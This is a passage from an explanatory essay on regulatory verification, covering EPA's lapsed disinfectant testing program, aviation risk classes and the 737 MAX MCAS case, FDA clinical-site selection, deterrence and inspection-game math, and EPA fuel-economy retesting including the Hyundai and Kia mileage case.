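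EPA promised to add custody procedures and to send inspectors out again. Custody procedures could make a failed test hold up in court, but they couldn't make the sample representative. Some companies declined to send samples. EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Risk-Based Strategy to Assure Continued Effectiveness of Hospital-Level Disinfectants* (2016) reports that EPA's staff also worried that others might make "special" batches for the test. A pass was therefore weaker evidence that the product worked than if the bottle had come from a shop, though a failure was arguably stronger evidence that it didn't, because the maker could have sent its best.

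EPA soon received far fewer samples. It tested 85 hospital disinfectants in 2011, 16 in 2012, 8 in 2013, 3 in 2014 and 1 in 2015. More than 300 registered products remained untested, although some were not in production. EPA said it had stopped actively asking for samples while it waited for an improved test method.

### What could explain the failures

For several reasons, a product can fail years after a company submitted honest data about it, so a failure rate of more than a third doesn't measure how often companies submitted misleading data.

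*The test may have been wrong.* EPA had paid researchers at the University of North Carolina to improve the main test. They reported that results differed extremely between laboratories, and blamed mostly the steel cylinders. EPA disputed their conclusions, and GAO couldn't separate valid criticism of the tests from the industry's interest in discrediting them. In one study, four manufacturers' laboratories tested products without knowing who made them, and three failed their own, which could mean that either the test or the products were bad.

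Bad luck with individual tubes can't explain the worst results, though. Under EPA's rules, only products with growth in four or more of 60 tubes were to be referred to enforcement, and about half of the 23 sampled failures were referred. A fairly good product, with growth in 1% of tubes, would reach four tubes in only about 1 in 40 of its failures. A laboratory mistake that spoiled many tubes at once could still produce such a result. But some products failed repeatedly or in more than one laboratory, and one failed 28 tests in a single state between 1983 and 1988.

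*The product may have aged.* Disinfectants can degrade in storage, and EPA required only one year of storage data, although it estimated that products took about 18 months to move through the channels of trade. The 14-year average measures time since a product was registered, not since the bottle was filled, so it isn't evidence of ageing. Ageing probably doesn't explain the 32 failures among samples that makers shipped themselves, because EPA had asked for products ready for release.

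*The factory may have changed the product.* A maker can alter the formula by accident or to save money, and poor quality control can spoil a batch. At least two states found disinfectants contaminated with bacteria. Other companies may also sell the same product under their own names, sometimes in hundreds of versions, and those versions don't always match the original. Such differences probably explain some of the failures, and 14 years is plenty of time for them to arise. A chemical analysis of each failed product could help show how many, but the published failure rates don't separate products with the wrong formula from those with the right formula that didn't work.

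*The original data may have been misleading.* The admissions that GAO collected make this very likely in some cases. In 1986, EPA told the makers of all 144 products with tuberculosis claims to submit new data, and the response is also suggestive. By February 1989, only 44 products had met the demand. The makers of the other 100 had dropped the claim, or the products had lost their registrations. Some makers may have decided that new tests weren't worth the money, but a company with a sound product and a valuable claim had good reason to pay for them.

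All four explanations are probably partly right, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed. The cause matters less to a hospital than to a prosecutor. A confirmatory or market test can catch a weak product whatever the cause, but an audit of the original study can't detect a change the factory made ten years later.

### Suspended again

In 2016 the EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that EPA suspend the program. EPA was then re-registering older disinfectants, which included requiring acceptable data on how well they worked, and expected to finish by fiscal 2021. The office thought testing a few products a year was redundant in the meantime. It wanted EPA to resume testing afterward, with periodic tests of the products that posed the greatest risks.

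Re-registration could replace results from outdated methods, and it covered far more products than the shrinking test program. But it relied on data from the companies, so they could still choose which results to submit, a possibility GAO had described in 1990. It also couldn't show whether the product a hospital had in stock still matched the one that had been tested.

EPA suspended routine testing in November 2017. Disinfectant makers offered EPA four ideas for a new program at a meeting in March 2018, according to their trade association's account, HCPA's *Antimicrobial Division meets with EPA Officials on Antimicrobial Testing Program* (2018). EPA published a draft strategy in August 2019 and planned to finish it in 2020 and start testing in 2022. When it announced the draft, EPA counted some 850 registered hospital disinfectants, from which the program would choose products to test.

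That schedule appears to have slipped badly. EPA's web page *Antimicrobial Performance Evaluation Program*, updated in June 2025, still describes the strategy as a draft. EPA's *Antimicrobial Pesticide Registration*, updated in January 2026, still describes routine testing as suspended. Hospitals can check which disinfectants have passed a government test in EPA's *Antimicrobials Products Tested or Pending Testing*, but its list dates from March 2018.

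## How regulators choose which claims to verify

EPA never had the money to test every disinfectant, so it had to choose which ones to test. Every regulator that relies on applicants' data must similarly triage, which means deciding which claims to verify, and how deeply, when there is no time to verify them all. A good triage rule directs inspectors to claims that are likely to be false or would do a lot of harm if they were. It should also be hard for applicants to manipulate, and the rules regulators use differ most in this respect.

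### Whether users can see a failure

EPA's rule on which pesticides need efficacy data, meaning evidence that a product works, starts from whether buyers can see the results for themselves. When GAO reviewed the rule in 1990, EPA had stopped requiring companies to submit these data for all but two groups of pesticides: disinfectants meant to protect public health, and products that control animals such as rodents, birds and skunks, which can pass diseases to people.

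This saved EPA a lot of work, because disinfectants made up about 4,100 of some 23,000 registered pesticides, or 18%, and EPA left buyers to judge whether most of the others worked. Companies still had to be able to prove that those products worked if EPA asked.

EPA considered how much harm a failed product could do, as well as whether the buyer would see the failure. People can see whether a poison has killed the rats, but EPA still wanted data, presumably because surviving rats can spread disease before the buyer finds out that the poison failed. EPA did not ask for data on products aimed at microbes that cause only slime or odors, because a failure is just a nuisance. In 2022 EPA added a requirement for data on products against ticks, mosquitoes and some other pests. The buyer may notice a bite, but any illness it causes can take weeks to appear.

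The rule takes little work to apply because EPA needs only the label. A company can't avoid it by describing its product as low-risk, because it would have to drop the claim itself. It can say only that its spray kills odor-causing bacteria, but then it can't advertise protection against *Salmonella*. The easiest way to exploit the rule is to rely on some shoppers not noticing the difference.

The rule also depends on buyers being able to tell why something went wrong. A farmer who sprays a field once a season may blame the weather for a poor result, and the crop is lost whether or not the farmer identifies the cause. The rule determines only which claims need evidence, so EPA still had to choose which of thousands of disinfectant claims to test.

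### Aviation's risk classes

Aviation regulators rank the parts of each project by risk to decide which to verify. A rule that exempted whatever passengers can see would exempt almost nothing, because they can't see most of what keeps an airliner in the air. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the result of this ranking its "level of involvement". Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same system and describes it in *Level of involvement (LoI) in a certification project*.

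The applicant first divides its project into items. Each item is a group of related tests, analyses and documents, such as those showing that a new wing flap is strong enough. The applicant then proposes how much of each item the regulator should check, and the regulator accepts or changes the proposal. Both sides consider four things:

- *Novelty.* An item is novel if the technology, its use or the method of proving it safe is new to the industry, the applicant or the regulator's experts. A material that rivals have used for years is still novel for a firm using it for the first time.
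- *Complexity.* An item is complex if the proof depends on difficult judgments, for example when test results need a lot of interpretation or a small change in an assumption could use up the safety margin.
- *The applicant's record.* The regulator rates the company's design organization from audits and earlier projects, if possible separately for each technical field.
- *Criticality.* An item is critical if a mistake could, for example, contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure, or noticeably affect the displays, controls and alerts that pilots use.

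Novelty, complexity and the applicant's record determine the likelihood that the design breaks a requirement without anyone having noticed:

| Applicant's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex, but not both | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low or unknown | Medium | High | High |

Likelihood and criticality then determine the risk class:

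| Likelihood of an unnoticed mistake | If the item is not critical | If the item is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| High | Class 3 | Class 4 |

The class guides how much the regulator does:

| Class | Applicant's data | Tests and audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews none | Attends none |
| 2 | Reviews a small part | Attends none or a few |
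| 3 | Reviews a large amount | Attends some |
| 4 | Reviews a large amount and interprets test results in detail | Attends many |

The regulator sometimes performs part of a test itself. When an applicant has to show how an aircraft handles, an EASA crew flies none of the planned test points for a class 1 item, a small number for class 2 and a large number for class 4, according to EASA (2024).

Suppose a company with a strong record is working on a critical item, meaning one that could contribute to a crash. If the item is novel and complex, the likelihood of an unnoticed mistake is medium. That puts the item in class 3, so the regulator reviews a large amount of data and attends some of the tests. If the item is neither novel nor complex, the likelihood is very low and the item is in class 1, so the regulator verifies nothing, even though a mistake would be just as deadly.

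The applicant's record matters just as much. The same critical item, if it is neither novel nor complex, is class 3 when a company with no record submits it. Class 3 is also the highest class an applicant with a high record can reach, so a newcomer's most routine critical work gets as much scrutiny as an established firm's most unusual work. This limit is reasonable if good companies stay good, but a record covers past projects, so a company's work can get worse before its rating falls.

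The system has some protection against bad proposals. The regulator can overrule the applicant and may look at any data, whatever its class. If nobody yet knows whether an item is complex or critical, both sides should assume it is. The applicant must also report problems that could change the regulator's involvement. The CAA always takes part in certain activities, such as approving a new flight manual.

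The division into items is easier for applicants to manipulate. When EASA consulted companies on its first draft, the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation complained that the agency had not defined an item precisely. EASA replied that it wanted to give applicants flexibility, and would question their choices only if they made them "to abuse the system". An applicant could therefore spread a new function across several items that each look routine, and EASA would have to notice the pattern before it could object.

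Dassault's main complaint was that the method was too much work. It argued that major changes usually involve something complex or critical, so few items would ever reach class 1 or 2. EASA answered that applicants in most past projects had proposed the right data for it to check. That is somewhat reassuring, but EASA is less likely to know about the cases in which an applicant left out something important.

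### Scoring the clinics in a drug trial

When the FDA audits a drug trial, all the clinics follow the same plan, and the agency must decide which few to visit. Hein, Rantou and Schuette (2019), in *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection*, studied five applications with an average of 304 clinics each, ranging from 29 to nearly 700.

The FDA's drug center began piloting a scoring system, the Clinical Investigator Site Selection Tool, in 2010. Its developers interviewed experts across the agency, listed 21 features that might predict trouble at a clinic, and had the experts rank them by importance. The developers then wrote a formula that converts each feature to a number, weights it and adds up the results. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) describes the tool as having 23 features.

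Alfaro lists the main inputs:

- the number of patients the clinic enrolled
- how well the drug appeared to work there
- the number of serious side effects
- the number of departures from the trial plan
- complaints about the clinic
- the time since the FDA last inspected it

Some of these inputs may be signs of bad data. Enrollment also measures how much damage bad data would do, since a clinic with 80 patients can distort a trial more than a clinic with two.

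Besides a clinic's score, staff consider how serious its departures from the trial plan were and whether the company had shut it down. They usually choose two or three clinics per trial plan. GAO puts the figure at three to five per application, but an application can include more than one trial.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, or 2,855 of an estimated 350,000. The FDA had no list of sites, so the office multiplied the 15,268 requests to begin testing a drug or device by 23, the average number of sites in a sample of trials. Allowing for sampling error, the share was between about 0.6% and 1.2%.

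Other ways of counting give somewhat higher figures. In fiscal 1999 the FDA inspected 468 of nearly 14,000 doctors who might have been running trials, or about 3%, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of Clinical Investigators*. The FDA still has no complete list of sites, so a current figure is hard to produce. But three to five clinics out of 304 would be 1% to 1.6%, so the share has probably stayed small.

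It is hard to say how well the tool works. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers 609 inspections of doctors running trials. The agency found problems serious enough for official action in 15 of them, or 2.5%, and lesser problems in another 110. Either serious problems are rare or the tool often misses them. The FDA would need to inspect a random sample of clinics to find out which.

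FDA staff also disagree about what counts as serious. Inspectors told GAO they were frustrated that problems they found did not lead to tougher classifications. In fiscal years 2000 to 2005, inspectors recommended official action in 195 drug cases, and the drug center changed the classification in 133 of them. This disagreement makes it harder to improve a scoring system, because nobody can be sure which past inspections should count as having found serious problems.

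Hein and colleagues compared the tool with software that looks for clinics whose data differ from the rest, and with a group of models trained on the results of past inspections. The methods often disagreed about which clinics looked suspicious. The software gives suspicious clinics low numbers, so perfect agreement with the tool's scores would have been a correlation of −1, but the average was about −0.2. No method was clearly the most accurate, though this is weak evidence against any of them because the researchers had only five applications and few inspection results. The disagreement does show that a clinic's chance of an inspection depends a good deal on which method the FDA uses.

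Another weakness is that the tool relies on clinic-by-clinic data provided by the companies. FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) makes a standard format for this data compulsory from December 2026. The format speeds up the FDA's choice of clinics to inspect, but it doesn't make the data accurate. A clinic that hides its departures from the trial plan will look safer than one that reports them. The FDA has some protection because its own records show when it last inspected a clinic, and a clinic that invents impressive results may attract attention because of them.

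### Scores, chance and complaints

A regulator can also choose at random, or wait for someone to complain. The three methods catch different things:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Problems like those seen before, and mistakes that would matter most | New kinds of fraud, and cheats with tidy records | Report fewer problems, or describe the work as routine |
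| Random choice | Any kind of problem, including ones nobody suspected | Most individual cheats, if the sample is small | Keep the worst cases off the list the regulator draws from |
| Complaints | Things that staff, patients or users can see | Failures that nobody notices or dares to report | Frighten staff into silence, or file false complaints about a rival |

Suppose that 6 of a trial's 300 clinics invent data, and the FDA inspects three clinics. If it chooses at random, it has about a 6% chance of inspecting at least one of the six. If it uses a score that makes each of the six five times as likely to be chosen as an honest clinic, the chance rises to about 25%. But if the six learn what the score measures and make themselves look perfect on it, the chance could fall to zero. Random choice is less efficient than a good score, but a clinic can't reduce its chance of inspection by making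 its records look better.

Regulators can also use random checks to estimate how common a problem is. EPA never randomly checked disinfectants nationally, so GAO had to rely on guesses about how many failed. The FDA can't draw a random sample of all clinics without a list of them. Officials told GAO that compiling one would be a poor use of resources, because one incomplete database already contains more than 350,000 doctors. But each application must list its own clinics, so the FDA could easily pick one of its two or three at random.

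Random selection would also make the FDA's choices less predictable. In a set of recent applications for brand-name drugs, about two thirds of the doctors running trials were outside the United States, but the FDA did most of its inspections of trial doctors domestically. Officials said that American patients were more relevant and that domestic visits made better use of staff time. Those are fair reasons, but favoring domestic sites also makes a careless clinic abroad less likely to be inspected.

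Complaints can expose fraud that no risk score would detect, because a nurse may know that a patient never existed even if the records look perfect. They can also arrive while a trial is still running. Routine checks of a trial's data usually came two or three years after it ended, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. But complaints are little help with products such as disinfectants, whose failures users can't see.

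The FDA's drug center receives 600 to 800 referrals a year, most of which are reports that ethics committees are required to send rather than tips from whistleblowers. It investigated more than 900 complaints in fiscal 2025, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2025). In the same year it assessed trial data for over 150 applications, which led to 21 formal findings of violations. When the FDA is short of inspectors, it puts inspections for new applications first, because it has promised the industry to decide on those by a deadline.

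The methods offset each other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. EPA, for example, retests some cars chosen at random and others because it suspects a problem.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Triage is least reliable when the regulator uses the applicant's own description to decide how closely to look. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example. Two of these airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

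In both crashes, a sensor on the outside of the aircraft wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that relied on one sensor at a time, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some maneuvers.

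The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. It keeps other parts, especially those that seem new or risky, for its own engineers to review. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own account of the 737 MAX to decide which parts to keep.

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, so it had a reason to make MCAS sound ordinary. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, describes the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting where staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more training. They decided to keep using the name inside the company but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. A Boeing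 employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, and it could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

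Boeing also judged how dangerous a failure would be. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would react within a few seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

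Official reviews traced much of the failure to this one-sided flow of information. The inspector general found that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a limited-use change to an existing system. In a second report in 2021, the office found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee accused Boeing of concealing crucial information and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient.

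A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. Boeing never assessed MCAS as a whole in its documents, and information about it was scattered among different groups at the FAA. The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. That review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

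In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

The FAA did not use the European matrices, and EASA first issued detailed guidance on them in July 2019, after both crashes. But applying them to MCAS shows how much the level of checking can depend on the applicant's description. Assuming Boeing's record was rated high, MCAS would have been class 1 if it was described as just an addition to speed trim, because it would have seemed neither novel nor complex. If it was described as a new use of the stabilizer that depended on sensors and pilots' reactions, it would have been novel, complex and critical, and therefore class 3. A false description could have reduced the checks from extensive to none, and any AI rule based on developers' own descriptions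 would have the same weakness.

EASA's current guidance treats changes to flight-control functions as critical. This alone would not have helped with MCAS, because a critical item is still class 1 when a mistake is very unlikely. One of the CAA's fixed rules might have helped more. It requires the regulator to take part whenever an applicant uses flight or simulator tests to judge how serious a handling failure would be, even if the applicant considers the item routine. Boeing had tested MCAS failures in a simulator.

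### The case for delegation

The FAA has reasons to keep letting companies approve their own designs. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that ending the practice would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also usually know the design better than anyone at the FAA could, and flying became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated a great deal of this work.

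A committee appointed by the transportation secretary made similar arguments in January 2020 when it recommended keeping the system. The safety record is evidence against the view that delegation inevitably produces unsafe aircraft. It is not strong evidence for delegation in particular, because better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer.

More FAA engineers might not have caught the problem with MCAS. If they had worked from Boeing's description, they would have seen a small change to a familiar system and spent their time elsewhere. The FAA can delegate most tests and many approvals to a manufacturer, but it needs its own way to check the facts it uses to decide what to delegate.

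### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner makers to tell the FAA about any system that changes the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. They must also explain what the system is for, how it works and how it can fail. This requirement would have covered MCAS whatever Boeing had called it. Like EPA's rule for disinfectants, it applies according to what the product does, which leaves the applicant less room to argue that the risk is small.

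The duty applies even when the FAA has delegated the approval, and it continues as the design changes. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions that depend on those assumptions. It now must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf at the largest manufacturers.

The disclosure duty is a permanent part of US aviation law, and the FAA issued a policy in 2023 on how companies should comply. Other parts of the reform have been harder to carry through. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its authorized employees to protect them from pressure, but managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. In late 2022, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from a deadline for modern cockpit alerts, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

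The FAA has also started to delegate more again. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare each new 737 MAX and 787 fit to fly. The FAA had taken this power away after the crashes and later production problems. These certificates cover finished aircraft, not new designs.

A company that knowingly withholds information required by the 2020 law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a new airliner, and the FAA can impose it only if the agency discovers what the company withheld.

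## How often a regulator must retest to deter false claims

A regulator that retests 15% of claims leaves the other 85% unchecked, however well it chooses. Retesting does little about false claims in that 85% unless the risk of a retest persuades companies to report honestly. How much that risk should deter a company depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much it would lose.

### The deterrence condition

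Misreporting does not pay when:

detection probability × penalty > gain

The detection probability is the chance that the regulator retests a false claim and finds it false. If a regulator retests 15% of claims, and a retest exposes 90% of the false ones, the detection probability is 0.15 × 0.90, or 13.5%. To deter false claims, the penalty must be more than 1 ÷ 0.135, or about 7.4, times the gain. If a false six-hour claim would earn the maker of a tick repellent an extra $1 million, the maker must expect to lose more than about $7.4 million if EPA finds out.

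That $7.4 million includes any profit the company has to give back. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) counts the fine separately from that profit, assuming that a company never keeps the gain from a false claim the inspector detects. The fine alone then needs to be only about 6.4 times the gain.

If retests still expose 90% of false claims, the necessary penalty falls quickly as the regulator retests more:

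| Share of claims retested | Detection probability | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 22 |
| 15% | 13.5% | 7.4 |
| 30% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 |

The condition assumes that companies weigh expected gains against expected losses, that they know the odds of being caught, and that the regulator can collect the penalty. Retesting almost nothing and threatening enormous fines would save on laboratory costs, but that policy depends heavily on all three assumptions.

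Some companies do weigh gains against losses. Several carmakers chose to pay fines for missing US fuel-economy standards because their less efficient cars were so profitable, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. But the person who writes a test report is an employee, who may earn a bonus this year for a result that costs the shareholders a fine in five years. That employee may not be deterred by a fine that would deter the board. Fines also can't directly deter honest mistakes, although they give companies a reason to check their work.

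The second assumption fails when a company can't pay the fine. If a small company's assets are worth only three times the gain, a fine of 7.4 times the gain deters it no more than a fine of three times the gain. The regulator would then need a better than one-in-three chance of detecting a false claim, which means retesting at least 37% of claims. A rich company may also escape the fine if the evidence is too weak to support it, as happened when EPA let disinfectant makers ship their own samples without documenting who had handled them.

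A company also acts on what it believes its odds of being caught are, and it may be wrong. If it wrongly thinks that nobody checks, it will cheat until a retest proves otherwise. It is worse for the regulator if the company knows that a particular kind of false claim would survive any retest. Outside experts told EPA's Office of Inspector General that they had expected penalties and damage to a company's reputation to be enough to prevent cheating (*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating*, 2018). But Volkswagen had designed its software to pass EPA's standard tests, so those tests had almost no chance of exposing it.

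### How many claims to check

A regulator may also want to know how many checks it needs to find out whether a group of claims contains any false ones. Suppose there are N claims, D of them are false, and the regulator checks n at random. If every check of a false claim exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims out of N, and C(N−D, n) is the number of ways to choose n that are all true. The fraction is therefore the chance that the regulator misses every false claim.

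If 2 of 20 claims are false and the regulator checks three at random, it has only a 28% chance of finding at least one false claim, because 816 of the 1,140 possible sets of three include neither. Ten checks raise the chance to 76%, and 14 raise it above 90%. If checking a false claim exposes it only 90% of the time, the regulator needs 15 checks instead of 14.

If 100 claims out of 1,000 are false, which is the same 10%, the regulator needs only 22 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks depends mainly on the share of claims that are false. A regulator with thousands of similar claims can therefore learn a lot from a small sample, while a regulator with 20 has to check most of them for the same chance.

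Deterrence depends on a company's own chance of being caught, which can be lower than the regulator's chance of finding at least one false claim. Suppose the regulator checks three of the 20 claims, two of which are false. If the false claims come from different companies, each company has only a 15% chance that the regulator will check its false claim. If both come from the same company, that company has a 28% chance that the regulator will check at least one of them.

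### Inspection games

So far we have treated the retest rate as fixed, but regulators and companies respond to each other. Mathematicians began studying this problem seriously in the early 1960s, when the US government wanted to know how to verify arms-control agreements. They call their models inspection games.

Avenhaus gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for traveling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors check fewer than 5% of passengers, dodging the fare is cheaper on average than paying, so everyone dodges, since the model assumes passengers have no scruples. If inspectors check more than 5%, everyone pays. But then the checks bring in no fines, so the transport company saves money by stopping them, and passengers start dodging again.

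In the only stable outcome, inspectors check 5% of passengers at random and 2.5% of passengers travel without a ticket. The average check then brings in €1.50 in fines, exactly what it costs, so the company has no reason to do more checks or fewer. Some cheating therefore remains, and the amount depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine, not on the price of the ticket.

Regulators don't run retests to make money, but they have the same reason to cut back when every retest confirms an honest result.

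In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the city's fare inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the inspectors checked about as often as the model recommended, and suggested that the shortfall arose partly because the checks weren't really random. Regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors and got away.

Random timing matters even more when a company can count the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic model by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. Suppose a regulator can make only one inspection in two years, and the penalty for being caught cheating equals the gain from getting away with it. If the regulator always inspects in the first year, the company cheats in the second. If it chooses the year by tossing a coin, the company does best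 to wait, because half the time the inspection will happen in the first year and the company can then cheat safely in the second. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator does best to inspect in the first year with a probability of one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second. A regulator with an annual quota of retests has a similar problem if companies can tell when it has used them up.

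The regulator can do better still if it commits in advance. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that if an inspector announces a random schedule, revealing the odds but not the targets, and is certain to keep to it, the other side has no reason to cheat while any inspections remain. It is hard to make this commitment believable, because tests that never find anything are easy to cut from a budget.

### How EPA retests cars

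EPA's program for checking fuel economy is close to what these models imply a regulator should do. EPA repeats about 15% of carmakers' tests, mostly at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2012 that was 150 to 200 vehicles a year, according to an EPA announcement republished by the National Law Review. Jalopnik's *This Is How Consumer Reports Figures Out Average MPG* still gave the 15% figure in August 2026.

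Besides its random picks, EPA targets cars with risk factors, such as new technology or earlier problems. After a maker submits a car's result, EPA staff decide whether to retest the car, according to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*. This order matters because a maker that knew in advance which cars EPA would test could report honestly on those and exaggerate the results for the rest. Because some retests are targeted, a car with familiar technology from a maker with a clean record probably has less than a 15% chance of a retest.

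Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, EPA can require a maker to hand over any test vehicle. If EPA's result is close enough to the maker's, EPA's figure becomes the official one. If not, EPA keeps testing until one of its results agrees with the maker's average or two of its own results agree with each other. If four tests produce no agreement, EPA rejects the vehicle's data. The regulation lets EPA decide how close the results must be.

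This procedure corrects exaggerations without punishing them. If a maker slightly overstates a car's mileage and EPA retests the car, the maker loses only the exaggeration. If EPA doesn't retest it, the overstated figure stands. Because the penalty is no larger than the gain, a maker can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain.

Deterrence therefore has to come from harsher measures. If EPA's results differ too much from a maker's, the agency may reject all of that maker's fuel-economy data until the maker finds the cause and shows that its data are valid. One bad retest can then delay a whole range of cars, which is a much bigger threat than a lower fuel-economy figure on one window sticker.

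The regulation also includes an odd "confirmatory test" that the maker runs at its own facility. It applies when EPA decides not to test a car itself and either the same configuration has failed an emission standard before or the maker's first test showed high emissions. If the second fuel-economy result differs from the first by 3% or more, the maker must test again or accept the lower figure. A car that first scored 40 miles per gallon (mpg) would face this choice if it then scored 38.5. If a third result differs from both earlier ones by at least 3%, the maker must run a fourth test or accept the lowest of the three.

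A repeat test by the maker may expose a lucky run or a careless mistake, and the maker can't quietly discard its first result because it has already submitted it. But the same company is testing the same car at its own facility, so the repeat will probably reproduce any bias in its methods.

If neither EPA nor the maker repeats a test, the regulation requires EPA to accept the original data. EPA can still reopen the matter if it later has reason to think the maker used faulty equipment or didn't follow the procedures.

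EPA publicizes its 15% rate, which works a little like Maschler's announced schedule, but the commitment is weak because the regulation allows EPA to retest cars but sets no minimum number. Several employees left the Ann Arbor laboratory in 2025, and a union officer blamed federal cuts, according to WEMU's *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025). It is unclear whether these departures have reduced the number of cars EPA retests.

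### The Hyundai and Kia mileage case

In November 2012 the affiliated South Korean carmakers Hyundai and Kia admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars sold in the United States. That was 35% of their vehicles from model years 2011 to 2013, according to F&I Magazine. Most ratings fell by 1 or 2 mpg. The highway rating of one version of the Kia Soul fell the most, from 35 to 29 mpg.

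The error came from a test that EPA had stopped checking. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers set to resist its wheels as much as the road and air would. To find the setting, the maker runs a "coastdown" test, in which a driver takes the car above 70 mph on a flat track, shifts into neutral and records how quickly it slows. If the maker reports too little resistance, the car will use less fuel on the rollers than it would on the road, even when EPA repeats the laboratory test with the maker's figure.

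EPA once hired an independent laboratory to repeat coastdown tests on up to ten vehicles a year, according to John German, who worked at the agency for 13 years. His account appears in *Can Consumers Trust The EPA Mileage Stickers On Cars?*, a newspaper article that the consumer group Consumer Watchdog republished. German said that EPA never found an error and stopped the checks about 20 years before the scandal. But a regulator should also expect to find no errors if its checks are deterring them.

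Complaints led EPA to the problem. About a dozen owners told the agency that their 2012 Hyundai Elantras fell short of the promised mileage, according to the Washington Guardian (2012). Consumer Watchdog also asked EPA to test the car, and people in the industry thought a rival had probably tipped off the agency. EPA's test results for an Elantra did not match Hyundai's data, and coastdown tests on production cars then showed more resistance than the two companies had reported. The cars had been on sale for about a year before EPA retested them, and EPA took almost another year to announce the result.

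EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes how the companies appear to have got such good numbers. They tested at temperatures where their cars coasted farther, and prepared the tires to improve the results. In some cases they relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. They also chose favorable results from many tests instead of averaging them, which is a form of selective submission. The companies blamed procedural errors. German didn't believe that explanation, but the case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether they had cheated on purpose.

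The costs were large:

- a civil penalty of $100 million, then the largest in the history of the Clean Air Act
- the loss of greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million, which carmakers could use to meet emission limits or sell to other makers
- about $50 million for better procedures and further audits
- more than $400 million that the companies set aside to compensate owners

These add up to about $750 million. The gain is harder to estimate, but the credits alone were worth more than $200 million, before counting any extra sales. With a 13.5% chance of detection, the expected cost of cheating would have been only about $100 million, which is too little to deter it.

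However, the companies had overstated 13 models, and EPA needed to catch only one to become suspicious of the others. If each model had an independent 13.5% chance of detection, EPA would have had an 85% chance of catching at least one. The expected cost would then have been nearly $640 million, more than three times the value of the credits. By this calculation, EPA's program should have deterred a company from cheating on purpose.

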